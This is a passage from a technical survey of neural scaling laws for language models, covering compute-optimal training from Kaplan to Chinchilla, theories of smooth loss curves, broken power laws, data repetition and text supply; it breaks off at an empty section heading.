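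Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their advice conflicted with their scaling laws. If the amount of training text grows as slowly as they advised, the loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03) under the data law, where C is compute, but it falls as C^(−0.05) under the compute law. The two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, with an uncertainty of about ten times in either direction. Beyond that point, at least one of the laws must fail. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in text.

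"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its compute and data laws cross as still many orders of magnitude away. Yet DeepMind soon trained a language model called Gopher with 5.76 × 10^23 operations, or about 6,700 petaflop-days. The paper conjectured that the crossing marked the limit of what models could learn from text, but a simpler explanation was that the paper recommended too little training data. If the amount of text grows as C^0.5, where C is compute, the data law permits the loss to fall as C^(−0.0475), close enough to the compute law that the conflict nearly disappears.

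For two years, developers mostly made models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Smaller models, more text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were much too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

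"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) included an analysis of models of fixed sizes, each trained for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the analysis identified the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. The best model size and number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

In another analysis, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets, the largest being 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each, giving the smaller ones more text. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models could not use all their text well and larger ones had processed too little. This best size grew in proportion to C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

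Finally, they fitted one formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor. The next term is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, and the last is the extra loss from having trained on only D tokens. To find the best division of a budget, one replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the N that gives the lowest loss. At that point

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

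so shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens, or the other way, no longer helps. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If the two exponents are equal, both grow as the square root of compute. The fitted formula gave C^0.46 for model size and C^0.54 for data.

All three estimates were well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They imply that a developer with a hundred times the compute should make the model roughly ten times as large and train it on roughly ten times as much text.

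### How the earlier advice went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Training usually begins with large steps and reduces them on a schedule, which helps the loss settle at a low value. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule length, about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. To estimate the result of a shorter run, they used the loss partway through, while the steps were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss.

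Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have. The error was largest at small compute budgets, where the best runs are short, and it made smaller models with longer training look preferable there. It shrank at larger budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different learning-rate schedules and found that they made little difference, but they had compared models at the end of training, while they advised stopping well before the end.

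The models in the 2020 experiments were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million, and at this scale the best model size no longer followed a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they might still be recommending models that are too large.

Small experiments do not easily reveal such a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Because loss changes so little near the best size, that size is difficult to measure precisely, and a small error in estimating how it grows with compute becomes a large one when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

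Hoffmann and colleagues tested their three analyses by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher. According to the analyses, the best size for this budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose 70 billion, a quarter of Gopher's size, and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as much text as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. It also needed less compute to run because it was smaller.

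This confirmed that Gopher was too large, but not that 70 billion parameters was the best size. The researchers had only two comparable runs at this scale, and a model with 50 billion or 100 billion parameters might have done as well. They also cautioned that some test text might have been in Chinchilla's larger training set.

### A loss prediction and its revision

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To predict Chinchilla's loss, set N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. Then N^0.34 is about 4,870 and the term for model size is 406.4/4,870 ≈ 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the term for data 410.7/2,520 ≈ 0.163. The predicted loss is

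1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The same formula gives 1.99 for Gopher. The improvement is small, but at this stage even small reductions in loss take a lot of compute. The formula predicts that a 35-billion-parameter model trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data from a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants fitted these points poorly and disagreed with the results of their other two analyses. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small. The published interval for the exponent of model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455, whereas the analysis with fixed compute budgets had given a range from 0.462 to 0.534. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would require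 more than 600,000 training runs.

Their own fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The losses below are calculated from the two sets of constants. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Constants | Model | Floor | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
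| Original | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refitted | Gopher | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Refitted | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The predictions differ by less than 2% for both models, but the difference between the floors is large relative to the loss above them. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.25 above the floor with the original constants and only 0.16 above it with the new ones. Two curves can therefore give nearly the same losses for existing models but different estimates of how much improvement remains.

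The refit supported the practical advice to increase model size and data at roughly the same rate. The original constants implied that developers should spend a growing share of their compute on data, and for Gopher's budget the formula had favoured a model of 40 billion parameters. With the refitted constants, the best model has about 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches the one Hoffmann and colleagues had built. Besiroglu and colleagues note that others have also found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, though one group found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for better text.

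The formula is still the most cited of its kind, according to Bryant and Liu's *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). It describes models that process each piece of text once, and does not distinguish new text from repeated text. It is also wrong for very small datasets, because the predicted loss becomes infinite as the amount of data approaches zero. A model that has learned nothing can treat every token as equally likely, which gives a loss of about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Bryant and Liu add that Kaplan and colleagues' raw data are not public, so later researchers have had to check that work with substitute experiments.

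### Predicting a result before it exists

A curve fitted to finished experiments is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand, even when both match the results equally well, because the person fitting the curve can choose the formula, the range and the runs to include after seeing the data. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, left the parameters that represent the vocabulary out of N because this gave cleaner trends. They also excluded single-layer networks from the compute law because the measurements had a lump where two-layer networks took over. The researchers explained both choices openly, and both are defensible, but nobody could have been certain beforehand that they were right for models a thousand times as large. In chess, the rule of 100 rating points per doubling fitted early programs well but overestimated Deep Blue's rating.

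Most of the learning curves from this period were fitted to results that had already been measured. The Bell Laboratories researchers, however, estimated the new network's error before the three weeks of full training. Hoffmann and colleagues also made a prediction in advance, about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Their fixed-budget experiments stopped at 3 × 10^21 operations, and they extrapolated the trend to choose the size of a model trained with 190 times that budget.

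OpenAI reported a longer extrapolation in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to the models' final losses. They used this curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to it.

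OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 was accurate over a ten-thousandfold extrapolation, which is a severe test of a curve. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute. OpenAI also reported the prediction only after it knew the result, and readers cannot tell how many similar predictions failed. It did have a strong practical reason to want accurate predictions, since a company about to commit its largest budget to a single run benefits from learning early that something has gone wrong.

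The prediction also applied only to a particular training method and a known amount of compute. It did not cover when developers would be able to afford the next ten-thousandfold increase, or whether they would find enough text for it.

### Loss on familiar text

All the language-model laws describe how well a model predicts text, mostly text similar to its training data. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a broad sample of web pages, none of which they had used for training. The losses were somewhat higher than on text like the training data, but fell almost in parallel with them as models improved. The laws therefore extended beyond one collection of web pages, though the models were still predicting ordinary English prose.

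Nobody fitted these laws to the ability to do a job or pass an exam. Kaplan and colleagues left open how the loss relates to such abilities, and suggested that smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, whose steady total doesn't show which inventions produced it. Chinchilla's results were an early indication that a lower loss doesn't reliably improve every ability. It predicted every category of text better than Gopher did, and scored higher on 51 of the 57 subjects in a large multiple-choice exam, but it did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

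## Why the loss curves are smooth, 2020–2026

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^225 different 50-token passages, far more than the 10^120 chess games Shannon estimated. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 × 10^12 tokens, so its training data contained almost none of these passages. Yet the loss of such models on new text falls along a smooth curve as they are scaled up. Several theories try to explain how this is possible despite the combinatorial explosion, but they disagree about whether the curve's exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls, comes from the data or from the network.

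Learning from examples has its own combinatorial explosion, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a program predicts house prices from d measurements, such as floor area and distance to a station, each rescaled from 0 to 1. If prices vary smoothly, the program can estimate a price from similar houses it has seen. To have one example in every cell of a grid with spacing ε, it needs about ε^(−d) examples. With ε = 0.1, that means 10 examples for one measurement, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten.

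Solving the same formula for ε gives a power law. A model that stores one number for each of m cells has a spacing of m^(−1/d), so its error falls smoothly as m grows, with an exponent of 1/d. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, recalls a classical result that smoother targets allow larger exponents, up to k/d if the first k derivatives are bounded, and that no reasonable model can do better without further assumptions. The explosion can show up as a small exponent, so a smooth curve is not evidence that it is absent.

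### Data near a surface

A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Most such lists look like static, and pictures of real objects occupy a tiny part of the space of possible lists. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper extends through three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that neural networks map their data onto such a surface, of fairly low dimension d, and use extra parameters to divide it into smaller regions.

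Dividing a d-dimensional surface into cubes of side s takes N = s^(−d) cubes. If the network fits a flat piece within each cube, the piece misses a smooth target by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of a small miss, so it is proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

and the exponent for model size is about 4/d. An exponent of 0.08 would imply d = 4/0.08 = 50. Halving the side of every region would then take 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many parameters, and would cut the loss above the floor by a factor of 16.

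Under this theory, a power law can hold over many orders of magnitude because even a small gain in resolution takes a huge increase in parameters. The theory also explains why Hestness and colleagues had found similar exponents across different network designs, since the surface depends mainly on the data and the task. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the argument to the amount of training data. Merging an image classifier's categories into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that networks mostly learn the structure of the images rather than the details of the task.

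The argument would be circular if d came only from the fitted exponent, so Sharma and Kaplan also measured it independently. They recorded the activity in a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs, treated each record as a point, and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^(−d), which is 25% in two dimensions and 0.1% in ten.

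For small networks trained to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the measured dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent. It also matched well for a simple classifier of 32 × 32 photographs. It did not match for language, where Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2.

Sharma and Kaplan note that 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data, is only a lower limit on the exponent. If a task splits into independent parts, a network can learn each part separately, and the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent. They confirmed this with a target that added a function of three inputs to a function of six. The exponent matched the six-input part, although the measured dimension was close to the total of nine. Language may split up in a similar way, but a lower limit is a much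 weaker prediction than an exact value. The measurement of dimension is also less reliable above about 20. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, it gave a dimension of only about 7, so language may not have a single dimension.

Including a loss floor in the formula makes the mismatch worse. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has one, and its exponent of 0.34 for model size implies about 12 dimensions, even further from 90.

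### Many small jumps

Hutter proposed a different source for the power law. His toy program memorizes items and their labels, and makes a mistake only when it meets an item for the first time. If item i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

Σ θ_i·(1 − θ_i)^n

Each term in the sum is the probability that the next item is i, multiplied by the probability that i has not appeared before. If m items are equally common, the sum is about e^(−n/m). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes such a curve as one that "breaks off" on logarithmic axes. But if the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), as it roughly is for words in text, the error falls as a power law, n^(−α/(1+α)).

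Even a very simple learner therefore does not always follow a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes another exception, an S-shaped learning curve for data generated by nested rules.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues replaced Hutter's items with skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. They assumed that a network has either learned a skill or not, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

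A small example shows how abrupt gains can add up to a smooth curve. Suppose skill k is needed in a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of all examples, so the first skill is needed in half of them, the second in a sixth and the third in a twelfth. The fractions add up to 1, and after the network has learned the first n skills, 1/(n + 1) of the examples still need an unlearned one. Suppose also that the network learns a skill completely once it has seen ten examples of it, and that each skill appears as often as expected.

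| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples still needing an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 315 | 0.32% |

Every hundredfold increase in data cuts the error to a tenth, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 0.5. When the network learns the hundredth skill, it goes from failing every example that requires that skill to solving all of them, but the overall error falls only from 1.00% to 0.99%. If there were instead 100 equally common skills, the network would learn them all at about the thousandth example, and the overall error would drop abruptly.

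Michaud and colleagues showed the same effect in real networks. They built a task out of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Across the six smallest of the seven models they tested, the loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, the k-th most common skill should have a frequency proportional to k^(−1.083). To look for skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would have changed the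 model's parameters in similar ways. One group contained tokens that were the next number in a sequence. Group size fell as a power of rank with an exponent of 1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. For most individual tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. They could explain this by assuming that most tokens draw on several skills, but they acknowledged that learning might be gradual.

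The relation between two exponents is a sharper test of the theory. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is α. A rare skill also takes more data to learn, so the exponent for data is α/(1 + α), which is always smaller. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 for model size predicts 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants come closer, with a prediction of 0.25 against a fitted value of 0.28, but the refitted constants predict 0.26 against 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

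### A power law from the network itself

In 2026 some physicists and computer scientists questioned the assumption that the power law must come from the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derived a power law from the softmax function, which turns a network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. With two candidates, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% if the scores differ by 1 and 99.3% if they differ by 5. Context often leaves only one or a few plausible next tokens, so the network needs large differences between scores to predict text well.

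Suppose that the network already ranks the candidates correctly and that training only has to increase the overall size of the scores, β. Once β is large, most predictions are nearly certain, and the remaining loss comes from cases where the two leading candidates are almost tied. The share of cases close enough to matter shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so the loss still to be removed is c/β for some constant c. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is c/β². Hence β³ grows in proportion to the training time t, and

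β ∝ t^(1/3), so the remaining loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Doubling the scores halves this loss but also cuts their growth rate to a quarter, so each halving of the loss takes eight times as much training in total. Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all updates, which is roughly proportional to the amount of text when a model reads each text only once. The derivation requires only enough variety in the data for near-ties to occur, not a power law in the data.

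In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) analysed the near-ties rigorously for a one-layer network, including the random noise in its updates. They found that the share of wrong answers also falls with an exponent of one third. Gradually reducing the learning rate moves this exponent towards one half but slows the fall in the loss. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of wrong next-token predictions fell with an exponent compatible with one third.

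Transformers also use softmax in attention, which determines how strongly each position in a text draws on each earlier token. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) built a small model with one softmax in the middle and another at the output. If either softmax had to put nearly all its weight on a few options, the loss followed the one-third law.

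### Testing the one-third law

Pythia suits such tests because its developers published copies of each model from many stages of training. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) fitted the exponent for training time as a free parameter and got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also looked inside the models and found that, late in training, the scores in some attention units grew roughly as the cube root of training time, but the scores at the output did not.

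They then trained a 160-million-parameter model to match the raw output scores of a trained copy, which removed the output softmax from the training objective. If that softmax had been the only bottleneck, the loss should have fallen much faster. Instead, the output scores levelled off, some attention scores kept growing, and the later part of the loss curve still had an exponent of about one third. This is evidence that attention causes the slow decline, rather than the output layer, as the first paper suggested.

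The two published data exponents for the Chinchilla experiments, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third. Liu and Gore also explain the exponent for model size, arguing that limited width leaves an error proportional to 1/width and limited depth leaves one proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is proportional to width² × depth, so if width and depth grow together, each is proportional to N^(1/3) and the combined error falls as N^(−1/3). If model size and data both grow as C^0.5, where C is compute, the loss above the floor then falls as C^(−1/6).

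The growth of the attention scores is the most persuasive of these results, because a loss curve alone could not have revealed it. The fits to the loss are weaker evidence, partly because each depends on an estimated floor. In their fits to the Chinchilla data, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at one third and left out the runs with too little training. A good match shows that those exponents are consistent with the data, but other exponents might fit as well. Most of the tests also come from one MIT group, and Liu and Gore say their hypothesis has not yet been fully verified.

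They also mention a theory that uses the statistics of language to predict an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for data, which agrees with early training. They suggest that both may be right, and that the data sets the exponent while predictions are still vague and softmax sets it once they become sharp.

### Where the curves should end

In every one of these theories the loss stops at the floor, but they differ about what may happen on the way there.

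| Theory | Source of the exponent | Possible change before the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Data near a surface | The surface's dimension | A shallower slope, if further progress requires resolving extra dimensions |
| Separate skills | How often each skill is needed | A sharp drop if the skills run out, or a new slope if rare skills follow a different pattern |
| Softmax | The slow growth of scores | A faster fall as the scores approach the size they need |

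Sharma and Kaplan compare the first case to a pancake. A model that divides the pancake into large regions can treat it as two-dimensional, but a model with small enough regions has to divide the thickness as well. If d rose from 50 to 60, the exponent would drop from 0.08 to 0.067.

The theories also differ on what happens when new text runs out. In Michaud and colleagues' account, a network cannot learn a skill that appears too rarely in its training text, however many times it trains on that text. Liu and Gore argue that pretraining is limited by the number of updates, not the supply of new text, so reusing a large and varied collection could keep the loss falling along the same curve. Experiments with repeated text could help decide between the two theories.

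None of these theories has been established. Sous and Winer (2026) write in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* that a comprehensive theoretical understanding "remains elusive". They propose another mechanism, in which features too rare to appear in the training data produce different exponents for data and model size. Because so many mechanisms can generate a power law, a good fit does little to identify the right one. The turning points are also hard to forecast because they depend on quantities nobody has measured in the largest models, such as the thickness of the pancake or the number of skills left to learn.

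### Escape or payment

Learning avoids the explosion in the number of raw possibilities. For the 32 × 32 photographs, Sharma and Kaplan cite other researchers who used stronger networks and found a dimension of about 8 and an exponent of about 0.5. At that exponent, four times as many parameters halve the error. If the photographs had filled all 3,072 dimensions, the exponent would have been 4/3,072, and halving the error would have taken 2^768, or about 10^231, times as many parameters. Regularities in the data removed most of the combinations, much as the assumption of short memory did in speech recognition, but no programmer had to specify those regularities.

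Theories differ on whether the small exponents in scaling laws reflect the part of the combinatorial explosion that learning does not avoid. In the surface theory, they do. With an exponent of 0.076, halving the loss above the floor takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. This closely resembles search, except in how the requirement grows. A search takes b^d steps, which grows exponentially as the depth d increases. A network needs on the order of (1/s)^d parameters, but the data fix d and only s has to shrink, so the number of parameters grows as a power of 1/s. If harder subjects have more dimensions, the exponential growth returns. Cutting the loss above the floor to a tenth takes about 10^12.5 times as many parameters when d is 50, and 10^25 times as many when d is 100.

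In the skills theory, a network can learn rapidly even if the exponent α is small. With α = 0.083, a network trained on ten times the data learns about 8.4 times as many skills, but its loss above the floor falls by only 16% because the new skills are seldom needed. Lighthill expected the combinations to multiply as a program's knowledge grew, whereas in this theory each skill takes up the same amount of the network. The theory assumes that skills are independent, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, may be more realistic. If useful work mostly requires unusual combinations of skills, the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described could return.

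According to the softmax theory, the slow progress has little to do with the number of possibilities in the data. Halving the loss above the floor takes 64 times the compute if the exponent is one sixth, and about a million times if it is 0.050, the value Kaplan and colleagues fitted without a floor. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore suggest that a network whose attention did not have to focus so sharply might learn faster. They also consider that intelligence may always require picking a few relevant things out of a vast number, in which case the slow curve may be unavoidable.

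## Where loss curves bend, 2022–2026

A loss curve bends when later measurements depart from the curve researchers fitted to earlier ones. Shrinking gains alone are not a bend, because a power law already predicts them. A bend has four main possible causes.

| Cause | What happens to the loss | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted curve left out the loss floor | Total loss flattens, but the part above the floor keeps falling at the old rate | A better formula, though nothing lowers the floor |
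| A change of regime | The exponent changes beyond a certain scale | Unclear until researchers know why it changed |
| An input runs short | Loss levels off above the true floor | More of that input |
| A poor training recipe | Larger models do worse than they could | Better settings or a different division of compute |

### A missing floor

Suppose a model's loss follows L = 1.8 + 2·C^(−0.15), where C is compute in arbitrary units and 1.8 is a floor that the loss cannot go below. Between C = 1 and C = 10,000, the loss falls from 3.80 to 2.30. A researcher who ignores the floor and draws a straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes gets an exponent of 0.054, almost three times too small. Even with this smaller exponent, the line overestimates progress, predicting a loss of 1.39 at C = 10^8, where the true loss is 1.93. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports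 that leaving out the floor can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two in practice.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compares predictions made with and without a floor for five real language models with 17 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The predictions used results from smaller training sets to estimate the loss after training on larger ones. Without a floor, they were typically off by 0.6% to 1.7%. Adding one made the errors 10 to 22 times smaller.

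Near the loss floor, a model can seem to stagnate even when it follows its scaling curve exactly. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was above the floor. Ten times the compute, well divided between model size and training text, would remove about a third of that 8%, lowering the total loss from about 1.97 to 1.92.

### When the exponent changes

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves whose slope changes. Astrophysicists had long used the same form for physical measurements. With a single break, it reads

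L = a + b·x^(−c) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−k·f)

Here x is the resource that grows, such as data or compute, a is the floor, and d is the value of x at the break. Far below d, the bracket is almost exactly 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c. Far above d, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f), so the whole factor becomes (x/d)^(−k) and the exponent changes to c + k. Progress speeds up if k is positive and slows down if it is negative. f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another factor of the same kind.

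The formula also shows why early measurements may not reveal a coming break. Suppose a break lowers the exponent by 0.1, and the largest experiment so far stops at a tenth of the scale where the break occurs. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, the loss above the floor is already 1% higher than the old power law predicts, which careful measurement might detect. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.1, the difference is about one part in a trillion.

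Caballero and colleagues found a sharp break when they trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size, but could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they needed data from 415 examples upwards, almost exactly where the break was. They concluded that no existing method can predict what follows a sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest run.

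The formula extrapolates well when the measurements already cover a break. Compared with four simpler formulas, it gave the best predictions on 50 of 72 image-classification tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks. But with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit explains little. For the loss of the five language models, adding a break to a power law with a floor improved the predictions in four cases, but by much less than adding the floor had. Bryant and Liu later found that a version with two breaks predicted the runs by Hoffmann and colleagues that used the most compute with an error of 6.7%, compared with 2.3% for the original Chinchilla formula. Their test was hard because it combined model size and data into a single quantity before fitting.

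A slope can also change so gradually that no single point marks the break. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted two power-law terms above the floor:

L = a + b·C^(−p) + e·C^(−q)

The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the other eventually dominates. For example, if the two terms are 0.9·C^(−0.3) and 0.1·C^(−0.05), their sum falls with an exponent of 0.275 at C = 1, but only 0.07 at C = 10^8. Such a sum can only become shallower, whereas Caballero and colleagues' formula can also become steeper.

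A loss curve can have two terms even when nothing has gone wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has one term for model size and one for data. If both inputs grow as the square root of compute (C), these terms fall as C^(−0.17) and C^(−0.14) with the original constants. Ferbach and colleagues trained all their models on 20 tokens per parameter, so both inputs grew this way and some bending was to be expected. Zhao recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

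### Reading the same text again

Developers who run out of new text can train a model on the old text again. One pass through a dataset is an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to find out how much repetition helps. Their largest model, with almost 9 billion parameters, had a final loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion.

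They replaced the amount of data in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an effective amount,

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass. They estimated the constant R\* at about 15. The next table applies the formula to a fixed collection of text.

| Epochs | Value compared with one pass over entirely new text |
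|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the collection |
| 2 | 1.97 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

The first few repetitions of a text collection are worth almost as much as new text. After 16 epochs, the value of each further pass drops quickly, and no amount of repetition is worth more than a collection 16 times as large. A loss curve fitted to single-epoch runs would therefore overestimate what a developer could gain from compute alone.

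Parameters also lose value when text is scarce, and according to the fit they lose it faster than repetitions do. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advised using more of any extra compute for epochs than for model size. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. A model with 27% fewer parameters than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model sized by the formula.

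These results are mixed evidence in the dispute over why the curves are smooth. Up to about four epochs, the loss stayed close to its curve, as Liu and Gore would expect. The later decline fits Michaud and colleagues' skills theory better. However, the collections were small by current standards, so a larger one might allow more repetition.

### A second floor

Too much repetition can do actual harm. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, including models trained for 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training, which their formula could not represent. Bryant and Liu's law from 2026 includes this overfitting. If E is the true floor and L₀ the loss of a model that has learned nothing, the law is

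L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, D the number of different examples, and T the number of examples processed, counting repeats. The three terms of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The loss is close to the floor when h is small and approaches L₀ when h is very large.

With unlimited training on a fixed dataset, the second term disappears. A larger model then reduces the first term but increases the third, so beyond a certain size the best achievable loss gets worse. For a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, this happened at about 250,000 parameters. The lowest value of h falls with dataset size D as D^(−αδ/(α+γ)), so a shortage of data creates a second floor above the true one. Researchers can tell the two floors apart by adding data, which lowers the second floor but would not move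 the true one.

Bryant and Liu tested the law on their own experiments and on five published collections of language-model runs, predicting either the runs that used the most compute or those that used the most data. The law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On Muennighoff and colleagues' highest-compute runs, its error was 6.0%, compared with 8.3% for their own formula. Bryant and Liu's experiments used in total about a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. The law's constants must be refitted for each type of network and training method.

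The best response to scarce data depends on its price. In one calculation, Bryant and Liu held the budget fixed and raised the price of data a thousandfold, roughly from that of web text to that of examples labelled by experts. The best number of epochs rose from about three to 1,250, the best model size fell from 4.4 billion parameters to 210 million, and the predicted loss rose from 2.14 to 2.66. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

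### How much text is left

Muennighoff and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and others that developers would run out of high-quality English text by 2024. But the Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, on more data than any earlier model. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

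A training run of 10^27 operations at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 58 trillion tokens, or 14 trillion if the model trains on everything four times. By the 2024 estimate, that much text exists. But Ord suspects that developers have already trained on all available books and that only marginal material such as Reddit comments remains. Gwern Branwen disagrees with him about how much a model would learn from the remaining text. In a comment on Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, he points out that Common Crawl, a widely used copy of the web, leaves out Twitter entirely, and that wealthy companies can license newspaper archives or pay people to write.

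Other kinds of data can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding code to the training data could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

### The wrong recipe

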